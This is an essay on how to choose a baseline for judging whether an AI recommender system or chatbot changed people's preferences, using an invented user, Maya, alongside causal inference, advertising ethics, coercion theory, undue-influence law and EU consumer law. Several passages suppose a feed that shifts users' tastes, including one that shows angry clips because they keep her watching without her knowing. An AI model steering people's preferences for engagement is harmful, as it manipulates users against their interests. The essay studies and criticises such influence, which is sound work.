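# What people would have come to want without AI: choosing a baseline for preference change

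## Why a baseline is needed, and what it has to specify

A baseline is the course of events against which researchers measure an AI system's influence on people. Video feeds, music apps, shopping sites and chatbots learn what their users like and choose what to show them, which helps shape what they like next. But people's wants also change without any software. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, list ordinary causes from the economics literature, including habit, satiation, growing older, conditioning and the influence of other people.

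The claim "The AI changed what she wants" is a comparison. It means that her wants differ from those she would have had otherwise, and it has no definite content until someone specifies the "otherwise". Carroll and colleagues ask, "relative to what?" Economists, judges and AI researchers have all had to answer this question, and they have answered it differently.

### Maya's year

Here, a preference means how strongly a person favours one thing over another at a given time, as shown by her choices, ratings or statements. These do not always match. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, while other social scientists often ask people directly, and psychologists also look at what people like or dislike. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may misreport what they want, that the wording of a question can sway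 the answer, and that choices reveal preferences only if the observer already assumes something about how rational the chooser is.

Suppose we measure an invented person's preference for political video by offering her a hundred pairs of clips, each with one political clip and one about something else, and counting how often she picks the political one. At the start of the year, Maya scores 30. After a year of using an app whose AI ranks the clips in her feed, she scores 70.

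It matters that the pairs are even, because what people pick depends on what they are shown as well as on what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a recommender system, the kind of software that chooses which items to show each user. The simulation assumes that a user's chance of picking a kind of item grows with both her liking for it and its share of the items shown. Under that assumption, if four-fifths of the clips on offer were political, Maya's odds of picking one would go from 30:70 to 120:70. She would pick politics about 63 times in 100 even though her preferences hadn't changed. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her clicks alone would wrongly conclude that she liked politics more than she did.

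Suppose someone could look up how Maya's year would have ended in other circumstances. Each of these endings is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something had been different.

| How Maya spends the year instead | Her appetite at the end | Measured influence of the AI feed |
|---|---|---|
| With a rival app | 65 | 5 |
| With friends' suggestions | 45 | 25 |
| With a feed of random clips | 40 | 30 |
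| With no phone | 25 | 45 |

The right-hand column shows the induced shift, which is her preferences with the system minus her preferences under the baseline. A company that wanted to look harmless would pick the rival app as the baseline, a campaigner against feeds would pick the missing phone, and neither would have to falsify anything.

Comparing Maya with her own starting point gives a change of 40 points. This comparison doesn't require imagining a different year, but it counts the effects of everything that happened to her in those twelve months as the feed's effect. The 40 points combine the change that would have happened anyway with the change the feed added. With friends as the baseline, 15 points would have come anyway and the feed added 25. With no phone as the baseline, her interest would have fallen by 5 points, so the feed added 45.

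### Measuring influence and choosing which wants to serve

People use baselines to measure how much a system influenced someone and to supply the preferences that the system ought to serve. These two uses are easy to confuse.

For the measuring job, the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues has a strict definition. A policy is a rule that tells a system what to do in each situation; a feed's policy turns the record of what Maya has seen and picked into her next batch of clips. The yardstick is the do-nothing policy, that of a system that is present but never acts. Under it a person's preferences still develop, along one path or, with various probabilities, along several. This is the natural evolution of her preferences. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it leads to any other distribution over paths:

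$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\xi^{\theta}$ is the sequence of her preferences over time and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the do-nothing policy. Because the condition covers the whole path, it detects influence that a comparison of end points would miss. If Maya's appetite had jumped to 80 in the summer and fallen back to 45 by the end of the year, the final gap between her and the Maya who relied on friends would be zero, even though their preferences had differed for months. The condition only determines whether influence occurred. Measuring its size, such as Maya's 25 points, also requires a measure of distance.

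A baseline also matters when deciding which preferences to serve. Suppose the company wants to do right by Maya by showing her political clips in proportion to how much she wants them. If it goes by what she wants now, it will show her 70 in every hundred clips, serving a taste that it partly created. If it goes by what she would have wanted with only her friends to advise her, it will show her 45. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare takes the second approach, scoring each action by the preferences the person would have held at that moment under the do-nothing policy, weighted by how probable each of those preferences was.

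A baseline can be useful for measuring how someone's preferences changed but a poor guide to what to show them. A parent who wonders what the phone did to Maya can sensibly compare her with a Maya who never had one, but it would be odd to base her feed on the tastes she would have had without a phone. Basing it on the 65 would be odder still, because that would treat a competitor's ranking as the authority on what she really wants.

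The size of an induced shift also doesn't settle whether the shift was bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story around an influence example, while keeping its mathematics fixed, can make the influence look welcome. Maya's numbers would fit a year of conspiracy clips or a year of good reporting that got her interested in her city council. In the second story, a system that held to 45 would be working against something she had learned. The main objection to serving counterfactual wants is that it gives up on any improvement the person would not have reached alone, which is a strange thing to ask of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

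### What to remove, from when, and what fills the gap

"Without the AI" sounds like a single condition. It leaves at least three things open, and Maya's figures depend on all of them.

A baseline has to specify what is removed. It could be the whole app, or only the ranking, so that the same clips arrive in random order. Carroll and colleagues used such a feed in 2022 as an approximation to having no recommender. It could be only the personalisation, in which case an algorithm would still rank the clips but everyone would get the same list, and Maya's tastes would drift with the crowd's. Removing all AI would be a much bigger change, because Maya's friends have feeds too, and many of the clips they pass on come from there. The figure of 45 is based on the assumption that her friends keep using their feeds. If no one had a ranked feed, her friends would recommend different things, and the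 example doesn't give enough information to tell whether Maya would end up above or below 45.

The less a baseline removes, the more of the surrounding industry it includes. Maya's app has an influence of 5 when measured against its rival, and the rival has an influence of minus 5 when measured against her app. But either app leaves her at least 20 points above where her friends would have left her. If every company uses its competitors as the baseline, each can truthfully report a small influence, and none of them reports the effect they have in common.

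The starting date matters as much. The figures in the table all run from Maya's first contact with the app. A designer about to replace the ranking needs to know instead what will happen to people from today on, given what they are already like. The main method in the 2022 paper predicts how existing users would develop under a new policy. An appendix covers the harder task of estimating a user's initial tastes from her record, then simulating her history from that point under another policy. Carroll and colleagues explain that earlier policies have already influenced users, so a forecast that begins today can miss the harm.

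Suppose Maya's new taste is now fixed, and she would stay at 70 next year whether or not she kept the app. Measured from today, the app's influence over the coming year is zero, because the change has already happened. A baseline reset every January would leave out the app's earlier influence each time. Measuring from her first use of the app has a problem too, since another app's ranking may already have shaped her original 30.

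Finally, a baseline has to specify what Maya does with an hour she does not spend on the app. The difference between 25 and 65 in the table depends entirely on this. The term "do-nothing policy" makes the question easy to overlook because it suggests an absence. A feed that does nothing is also hard to picture, and it is unclear whether it would be an empty screen. Carroll and colleagues (2024) concede that the idea is difficult to define in practice. They defend it as a tool for theory and add that designers should be more careful about influence where it is especially hard to define.

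Experimenters face the same problem and have to choose a concrete baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the effect of conversations with an AI model against a group who got flip cards. On health topics, people who talked to a model that the researchers had not explicitly steered were less likely to end up with a strengthened belief than people who got the cards. This result only compares the conversations with the cards, so it doesn't show that talking to the model weakened anyone's belief. Both may have strengthened people's beliefs, the conversations less often.

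### The year nobody sees

Only one of Maya's years took place. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his notation a unit $u$, which may be a person or a piece of laboratory equipment, can receive a treatment $t$ or a control $c$. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where each $Y$ is the outcome that would follow. For Maya, with friends as the control, this is 70 − 45. One can observe either term but never both. Holland stresses that an effect is "always relative to another cause", which is the statistician's form of "relative to what?".

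*Problem of causal inference* illustrates the point with a patient called Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody will ever know that. At least half of the information needed to calculate the effect is missing. For Maya, who has one actual year and four alternatives, four-fifths is missing.

Switching off Maya's feed and watching what happens would not be a sound test of its effect on her. Holland explains that such a test works for a light switch because the lamp behaves the same way on every occasion and an earlier flick leaves nothing behind, conditions he calls temporal stability and causal transience. Maya meets neither. She is a year older, and there may have been an election. A year of the feed may also have left a lasting mark on her, and whether it did is what the experiment is meant to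 find out. Comparing her with a cousin of similar age and tastes does not solve the problem, because it assumes that the cousin would have responded exactly as she did.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. If chance decides who gets the AI feed and who gets friends' suggestions, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including how they would have responded to either, and the difference between the group averages is a fair estimate of the average effect. Without randomisation, people who sign up for a video app may already have been turning towards politics, and the comparison would mix their leanings with the effect of the feed.

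Randomisation cannot recover the effect on any one person. Suppose that in a very large trial half of the friends group ends the year at 30 and half at 60, an average of 45. In the feed group half end at 55 and half at 85, an average of 70. The trial gives a good estimate of the average effect, which is 25 points. But the results would be the same whether the feed added 25 points to everybody, or added 55 to the people who would have been at 30 and subtracted 5 from those who would have been at 60. A participant who finishes at 55 may therefore have gained 25 points or lost 5, and adding more participants would not show which.

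Researchers can check whether an effect is the same for everyone by splitting the sample on something they recorded beforehand, such as starting appetite. If the effect differs between the subgroups, it is not constant. If it does not differ, a constant effect becomes more plausible but is still an assumption. Holland points out that when effects vary a good deal, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully it has been estimated.

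Whether an average is enough depends on the job. It is enough for an education official who has to choose one reading programme for a whole state, which is Holland's example, and for a regulator who asks how a feed affects its users as a group. A company that wants to serve the preferences Maya would have had needs a figure for her alone. No trial supplies that, so it has to come from a model of how people like her change. If the model is wrong, the error may go undetected, because there is no record of the year Maya would otherwise have had to compare it with. That is one reason Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 method on simulated users. They had written the rules by which those users changed, and they could run the same year again.

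## Advertising and the wants it creates: Galbraith against Hayek

Economists argued about what people would want without advertising long before anyone built a recommender system. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, quotes Frank Knight complaining in 1934 that markets tend to "produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, turned that complaint into an argument against treating ever-higher output as the main goal of a rich country.

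### The dependence effect

An extra loaf means less to someone who already has plenty of bread, so one might expect extra output to matter less as a country gets richer. Galbraith described how economists avoided that conclusion. They declined to rank goods by importance or to compare a person's satisfaction at different times. The man who now buys cable television and eccentric loafers once needed a roof that didn't leak, but "he is a different man", and economists had no common standard for the two satisfactions. So they took the fact that he wanted the goods as reason enough to make them.

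Galbraith accepted these rules for the sake of argument, but objected that wants can justify production only if they exist independently of it. In a rich country, he argued, people want many things because somebody produces them. Sometimes this happens passively, when people come to want what their neighbours have bought, and sometimes producers create the wants through advertising. He called this the Dependence Effect. Where it operates, production satisfies wants that it created, so one can no longer assume that people are better off with more output, and their welfare "may be the same."

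Galbraith did not object to silly wants as such. In his example, if demons gave a man a new passion every morning, for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next, it would make sense to supply them. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and satisfying each passion only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also imagined a philanthropist who raises money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

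Galbraith's baseline is a consumer exposed to neither the advertising for a product nor the example of people who already own it. Against that baseline, a contrived want is entirely induced shift. He valued goods by the wants people would have had under the baseline, so he put the "utility or urgency, ex contrivance" of goods they would not have wanted at zero. Scoring an AI system's actions by the preferences a person would have had under the do-nothing policy uses the same method.

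Galbraith also argued that wants an advertiser can create must not be very urgent, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. This holds for food but fails where people don't know what they need. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure may need treatment urgently but will want it only after somebody tells him about the condition.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in a 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thought our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he argued that if wants were unimportant because they were learned, all of human culture would be unimportant too.

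Hayek's example was literature. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools set out to give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to help. A pupil who loves poetry only because of a good teacher still gets something from the poems.

Hayek also objected to the phrase "creates the wants" because it suggests that producers decide what consumers will want, which Galbraith never said outright. Every producer tries to do so, but how far one succeeds depends on its competitors and on everything else that influences the buyer, above all the example of other people. Hayek conceded that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

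The disagreement was also political. Galbraith believed rich countries spent too much on private goods and too little on schools, parks and clean streets. Hayek thought the dependence effect made it look scientific to force people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

### Where each argument goes through

Hayek's example of literature refutes the claim that satisfying a created want is worth nothing, but not the more modest claim that doing so is weak evidence that anyone is better off.

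The hospital story shows why. A bed is worth a great deal to an injured pedestrian, but the doctor's driving and the bed together do him no good. Suppose a man rates his contentment at 50. An advertising campaign for espresso machines lowers it to 44, and buying one brings it back to 50. Once he wants the machine, it is worth 6 points to him, but the campaign and the machine together are worth nothing. Now suppose a teacher gives a pupil, also at 50, a taste for novels. Without a book to read she is at 48, and with one she is at 58. The teaching and the book together are worth 8 points, though a sales ledger would record the purchase of the book in the same way as the purchase of the machine.

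Galbraith was right that a purchase doesn't prove the buyer gained, but wrong to put the gain at zero. A new want can be mainly a lack or mainly a new source of pleasure, and neither man offered a way to tell which. My figures for the espresso machine depend on comparing the man's contentment before and after the campaign, and Galbraith had agreed to argue without such comparisons. He can therefore say that the gain is unproven, but not that there is none.

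Hayek's point about determining wants depends on whose influence one measures, because he considered one producer at a time, while Galbraith considered production as a whole. In the 1998 edition of his book, Galbraith recalled that textbooks had answered him with the Edsel, a car that Ford promoted and the public refused to buy. The Edsel shows that Ford could not make people want that car, but it is little evidence of how much people would want any car if no company had ever advertised one. Maya's video feed likewise looked almost harmless when compared with a rival app.

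Hayek also relied on the fact that shoppers see competing offers and what their neighbours do. He thought the neighbours' example would soon offset even a monopolist's pressure. Both protections are weaker if one system picks most of what a person sees, including which of her friends' posts reach her. Only experiments can show how much weaker they are.

Hayek's concession is more awkward for him than he seems to have noticed. If the origin of a want had no bearing on its worth, it wouldn't matter whether a producer had determined it. By granting that it would matter, he allowed that a want can be suspect because of how it came about. On his view, social learning in general doesn't make a want suspect, but deliberate control by one party might.

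### Is the want still the buyer's own?

Philosophers of advertising took up the question of control in the 1980s. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Robert Arrington accepted Hayek's point about culture and looked for another way to tell which desires are a person's own. He borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that desire, so it is not truly his. If a man sees a commercial for Grecian Formula 16 and longs to look younger, the longing is his own if he is content with it, even though the commercial caused it.

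Arrington thought that most desires induced by advertising were like this. His evidence was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". He made an exception for his desire for A-1 Steak Sauce, which he disowned. He hated the brand's commercial and could not forget it.

Arrington also answered a counterfactual argument from the philosopher David Braybrooke, who had suggested that a consumer with better information, less muddled values and a wider choice of goods might want something quite different, and that his present wants therefore owed more to advertising than to his real inclinations. Arrington called this argument empty. We would not want shelter in a tropical paradise, or youth if we were immortal. Every desire would be different in a different enough world, so the possibility of wanting something else doesn't count against the desires that come from advertising.

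That is a fair answer to loose talk about what people "really" want, but Braybrooke named particular changes, and they are not much like moving to the tropics. A house is less useful in the tropics, so it makes sense to want one less there. Correcting a buyer's false belief about a face cream leaves the cream as useful as it was, so if the want then disappears, it depended on the mistake. A baseline that removes one known falsehood therefore shows something about the want that a baseline on another planet does not.

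Arrington had a better reply when he turned to rational choice. Nobody can know all the facts about a product, and not all the available facts are relevant, so anyone who appeals to the informed consumer has to specify which facts that consumer knows. Franklin and colleagues raise a similar problem for the many theorists who treat the preferences a person would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time as the authoritative ones. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional and caught up in events. Choosing the calm, informed self as the standard therefore already involves a preference about preferences.

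Crisp argued against Arrington in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987) that persuasive advertising overrides people's autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, illustrates the exchange with Coca-Cola. A drinker may be happy to want a Coke, which satisfies Arrington. Crisp replies that the drinker also has a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without knowing it, so a want planted that way always conflicts with that desire. And if the advertisement worked by tying the drink to an unconscious wish for youth, she can't weigh that wish when she decides, because she doesn't know it is affecting her.

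Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about what counts as control. Arrington required that the controller ensure every necessary condition of the act. Crisp imagined an Evil Genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig, relying on a desire the victim already has. The genius does not ensure every condition, yet most people would say he controls the dancer. The example is also a problem for Hayek, because a producer could influence a want without fully determining it and still be doing something much worse than adding one more item to a shop window.

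I find Crisp's argument stronger against hidden techniques than against advertising in general, because it depends on the buyer not knowing how the advertisement works on her. For other advertising, Arrington's best point still holds. If a person has thought about a desire and is glad to have it, a critic who says it isn't her own needs some authority for overruling her. Arrington's evidence from repeat purchases is weaker. Lippke argued in 1989, as Aylsworth reports, that advertising sells a whole consumer way of life along with particular goods. If so, it may also have produced the approval people feel when they examine their desires, and they would buy again without regret whether or not it had.

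Aylsworth objects that Crisp condemns too much. He cites Sneddon's example of a benevolent neuroscientist who alters a woman's desires to help her keep to her plan of drinking more tea, and notes that she might be grateful. Aylsworth therefore adopts a test from the philosopher John Christman. Under this test, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to that process, provided that her reflection is minimally rational and uninhibited.

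Galbraith imagined that the want had never arisen. Christman's test is also counterfactual, but he imagines that the person still has the want and learns how she got it. Researchers can't observe either counterfactual directly, though they can explain the process to her and ask what she thinks of it. Lippke's worry applies here too, because the person has already been through the process when she answers.

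### Wants formed by having little

Galbraith treated the wants people would have without advertising as the sound ones. Work on adaptive preferences, which change to fit what people can get, gives reason to doubt this. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was interested in how the fox's preference changes without his choosing it, which he contrasted with deliberately training oneself to want less.

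Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Close to half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and seemed to feel no grievance about their situation until a government programme began to discuss it with them.

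Advertising had not caused these women's low expectations. Measured against a baseline without the government programme, their wish for clean water is correctly classed as an induced shift. But a system that served the wants they would have had without the programme would have left them drinking bad water.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) warns against distrusting every adapted want. People constantly fit their wants to what is possible, and they are often right to. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love coaching is not deceiving himself as the fox does. Bruckner proposed sorting good adaptations from bad by the person's own appraisal. His test shares a weakness with Arrington's, because a woman who has never known anything else may approve of her low expectations. The alternative is for someone else to decide what she ought to want, and it is not obvious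 who that should be.

### Dependence on an influence, and objections to it

Arguments about advertising tend to confuse the claim that a want would not exist without some influence with the claim that the influence was objectionable. A pupil's love of poetry can depend entirely on her teacher's influence, yet nobody objects to that influence.

An influence can also be objectionable without changing what the person ends up wanting. Suppose a salesman lies to a woman to make her want a car, but she would have wanted the same car a week later, after riding in her neighbour's. By the end of the month the induced shift is zero. Measuring the shift can't show whether he treated her badly unless the baseline already includes that judgement, as a moralised baseline does by comparing what happened with what ought to have happened.

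When discussing AI systems, Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They define preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that leads to a liking or disliking, so a change in Maya's taste for political video counts as preference change whatever caused it. They reject nudge designers' common defence that nudges only influence behaviour and leave every option open, because people often come to like what they have got used to doing.

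Franklin and colleagues judge whether a preference change is permissible by looking to people's preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be happy with a new taste and still object to the way she acquired it, which is close to Crisp's point about Coca-Cola. Crisp could have used their caution that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A drinker who loves Coke and is mildly annoyed by its advertising has not necessarily lost her autonomy.

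They collect criteria from other writers rather than drawing an exact line between permissible change and manipulation. Colburn argues that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference, whereas learning passes his test. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", which discourages people from doing what is good for them or encourages them to defeat their own aims. Thaler and Sunstein defend influence that avoids coercion and helps people towards goals they already have.

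These criteria give different results for Maya. Suppose her feed shows her many angry clips because it has learned that they keep her watching, and she doesn't know that this is the reason. That fails Colburn's test. If the company explained the ranking and she understood it, the feed might pass, but it could still be sludge if the ranking served the company at her expense. If the feed instead gets her interested in her city council, it gives her a new goal, which falls outside what Thaler and Sunstein defend. Franklin and colleagues leave the question of when changing people's preferences is appropriate to future work.

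Applying Colburn's or Sunstein's test doesn't require knowing how Maya's year would otherwise have gone, since both concern how the influence worked on her. Thaler's test does need a baseline, because whether the feed was bad for her depends on what she would have done with the time.

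## Coercion, wills and the EU AI Act: what someone would otherwise have done

Judges often have to decide whether a promise, gift or sale is valid when someone made it under pressure from somebody else. Coercion normally makes consent invalid and excuses people from blame for what they did under it, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*. Philosophers found that they needed a baseline to say which kinds of pressure amount to coercion.

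### Threats and offers

In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick observed that threats normally coerce people and offers normally don't, though both take the form "if you do this, I will do that". He told them apart by comparing the consequences of a person's act under the proposal with what they would have been in the normal or expected course of events. A proposal that makes the consequences worse is a threat, and one that makes them better is an offer. A passer-by expects to keep both her wallet and her life, so a robber who makes her choose between them threatens her. A shopper expects to leave without a coat if she doesn't pay for one, so a shopkeeper who names a price makes her an offer.

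Nozick then described an owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave now does a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary day is worth 0 to the slave, a beating −10 and the task −3. Under the proposal, the slave gets −3 if he obeys and −10 if he refuses. Without it, he could expect to be beaten and get −10. Compared with that baseline, refusing leaves him no worse off and obeying leaves him 7 points better off, so the proposal is an offer. But morality requires the owner not to beat him at all, which would give him 0. Compared with that baseline, he loses 3 points by obeying and 10 by refusing, so the proposal is a threat.

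The robbery case doesn't show this split. Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* lists several things one might say about the passer-by: that she expects to keep her money, that she wants to, or that she has a right to. These all give the same baseline. They give different baselines for the slave, who wants an ordinary morning and has a right to one but doesn't expect it.

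Nozick's solution was to use as the baseline whichever course the recipient prefers, the predicted one or the morally required one. The slave prefers the morally required course, so the owner's proposal is a threat. In another of his cases, an addict's regular dealer, who normally charges $20, says that today he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. The predicted course is an ordinary sale, and the morally required course is presumably no sale at all. The addict prefers the sale, so this too is a threat. If the police have arrested his dealer and a stranger makes the same demand, the addict would not expect a sale, so the stranger is making him an offer.

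This rule takes the recipient's preferences as given. That is reasonable for a slave who doesn't want a beating. It is much less helpful for Maya, because a year of the feed would have helped to shape her answer about whether she preferred that year, much as adaptive preferences shape the answers of people who have had little.

Harry Frankfurt thought the expected course too unstable to serve as a baseline. His example, according to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises his prices. This leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is still only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the consequences under the proposal with what they would be without the proposer's own contribution. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods, so he is making an offer at any price. Without the owner's blows, the slave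 would not be beaten that morning, so the owner is making a threat, and classifying it this way requires no moral judgment.

Subtraction does worse with a boat owner who will pull a drowning swimmer out of the sea for $10,000. Without him the swimmer would drown, so by this test he too is only making an offer, though most people would feel the swimmer had no real choice. Measuring an AI system against the do-nothing policy is the same kind of subtraction, and it would also fail to flag a system that gives people some help but withholds the rest until they pay.

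The baseline also depends on how much of the actual situation one removes. The slave would have a quiet morning without the blow, but without his owner he might belong to a neighbour who beats him harder. A passage on the minimum wage that Julian Sanchez criticises on his blog removes much more. It treats the law as a government's proposal to enforce employment contracts above a certain wage and penalise those below it. The law seems to coerce nobody when compared with a government that enforces no employment contracts, since employers and workers are better off, but it leaves some of them worse off than they would be under a government that enforces every contract.

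### The moralised baseline

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) considered three ways to set the baseline: what usually happens, what the person expects, and what the person has a right to. He relied mostly on the third, which is a moralised baseline. On this view, someone makes a threat when he proposes to treat another person worse than that person has a right to be treated. Robbery is therefore coercive even on a street where thieves rob everybody. A plea bargain is a threat if the prosecutor has no evidence for the heavier charge. If she could properly bring that charge, the lighter one improves on what the defendant is entitled to.

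The usual objection to a moralised baseline is that it assumes the moral verdict it was meant to support. Some critics of capitalism argue that it is unjust because employers coerce workers whose only alternative is poverty. With a moralised baseline, one first has to decide whether the workers have a right to something better than poverty. If they do, the wage offer is coercive because the arrangement is unjust, so the coercion can't be part of the case for calling it unjust. Yet people on both sides have long argued about whether wage offers are coercive as though they could settle that before deciding whether the arrangement is just.

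The objection is weak in the slave's case, because we know without a theory of coercion that the owner may not beat him, but it is strong where the right itself is in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also held that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim. That is fair, but we then have to settle what is at issue. Nobody has settled whether a video app owes Maya balance, accuracy or only the clips she asks for, so measuring her year against what she would have wanted if the app had treated her properly would assume an answer.

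### Undue influence over a will

In inheritance cases, courts may have to judge what a particular person would have done, usually when she can no longer tell them. They can set aside a will or gift obtained by undue influence, which Church Law & Tax's *Undue Influence* explains has to be more than persuasion or suggestion. Section 8.3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Property, a summary of the law that state courts can adopt, requires that the wrongdoer overcame the donor's free will and so caused "a donative transfer that the donor would not otherwise have made".

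Carla Spivack's *The Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence* (2010) recounts the Pennsylvania case of Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman who met a man called Roger. He helped with chores around the house, and she came to depend on him as the only person she saw much of. Within months she made a will leaving him nearly everything. No one could rerun those months without Roger to see what will she would have made. The ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence* points out that someone challenging a will has to prove how a long relationship worked when one of the two people in it is usually dead.

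The Restatement therefore lets challengers rely on circumstantial evidence that the donor was susceptible to undue influence, that the alleged wrongdoer had the opportunity and the disposition to exert it, and that the result appears to be its effect. Only the last bears directly on what the donor would otherwise have done, and it is a judgement about how the will looks.

A presumption makes the challenger's task easier still when the alleged wrongdoer had a confidential relationship with the donor and there were suspicious circumstances around the preparation or signing of the document. According to ALI's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024), the Idaho Supreme Court adopted this rule in 2022 in Gestner v. Divine, where disinherited beneficiaries challenged a change to a family trust. They pointed out that the surviving settlor, their stepmother, lived with the successor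 trustee and relied on that person's care.

Under the Restatement, the presumption of undue influence requires the beneficiary to produce some evidence, such as evidence that the donor had independent legal advice. If he produces none, the challenger wins, though nobody has established what the donor would have done. If he does produce some, the challenger still has to persuade the court. Pennsylvania's rule in the Lakatosh case was harsher on the beneficiary, Roger. Once the challenger had shown a confidential relationship, a substantial benefit and a weakened mind, Roger had to prove that he had not used undue influence. If a judge hears all the evidence and thinks it equally likely that the donor would or would not have made the same will, the challenger loses under the Restatement and the beneficiary loses in Pennsylvania. The judge's belief about what the donor would have done is the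 same in both cases, and the outcomes differ because the burden of proof falls on different parties.

Judges cannot observe what a donor would have done without the influence, so they rely on indirect evidence such as the Restatement's list of suspicious circumstances. They consider whether the new will departs sharply from earlier ones, which compares the donor with her own starting point. Haste, secrecy and the beneficiary's part in drawing up the document concern how the influence worked. Judges also ask whether a reasonable person would find the result unnatural or unfair, which is a moralised baseline. Each of these can mislead. People do change their minds, and the last test favours relatives. Horton and Weisbord report in *The New Undue Influence* that judges and juries use the doctrine's vagueness to protect a dead person's family at the expense of non-traditional relationships.

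The remedy can also use a different baseline from the test. Suppose a widow's will leaves her $300,000 to her niece, but a carer bullies her into making a new will that leaves it all to him. Without the bullying, she would have left him $50,000 out of gratitude for two years of help. That is what she "would otherwise" have done, but no document records it. If the court strikes down the new will, the old one will usually apply, and the niece will get the whole $300,000.

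Restoring the starting point also does little to deter the carer. The ACTEC Foundation notes that under the common law someone who tries undue influence has relatively little to lose. He keeps the money unless somebody sues, and even then he may lose only the money and the cost of defending the will.

### The average consumer

EU consumer law usually judges what someone would otherwise have done by reference to an average consumer rather than an actual person. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers what businesses do to sell to consumers. Its general test prohibits a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes "a transactional decision that he would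 not have taken otherwise". The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect (Lewis Silkin, *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test*, 2024). If a business targets a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group instead.

Judging by a typical person's reaction makes the counterfactual much easier to handle. Suppose a lender presents a loan and an insurance policy together to a hundred borrowers and forty take the insurance, when only twenty-five would have taken it if the lender had presented it separately. Fifteen people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but nobody can tell which fifteen. An authority applying the directive doesn't need to identify them, or even to establish that there were fifteen. It judges how a typical borrower would probably react. Its judgement therefore depends heavily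 on how careful it assumes that borrower to be, because the presentation would rarely sway someone who read every line and weighed every cost.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered such an offer in Compass Banca (C-646/22) in November 2024. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) explains that the Italian lender Compass Banca had presented personal loans together with insurance, a practice the Court called "framing". According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), the Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, now that research had shown that people's rationality is limited.

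The Court accepted that an average consumer may have cognitive biases, and that being reasonably well-informed doesn't make him immune to distortion. But according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), it held that a risk that some bias will come into play isn't enough to show that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Luzak (2025) also notes in *European “consumer” notion* that the general test doesn't catch a practice that would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". The test can therefore leave people who are unusually easy to influence unprotected, unless they belong to a group that the business targeted or should have had in mind.

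The Court also accepted that an authority which finds such a practice unfair may order the lender to leave a reasonable interval between signing the two contracts, unless a milder measure would be enough. This is a clever remedy because it reveals part of the counterfactual. Borrowers who come back a week later and still want the insurance probably wanted it for itself. The test is imperfect, since some will buy out of habit or because they remember the first sales pitch.

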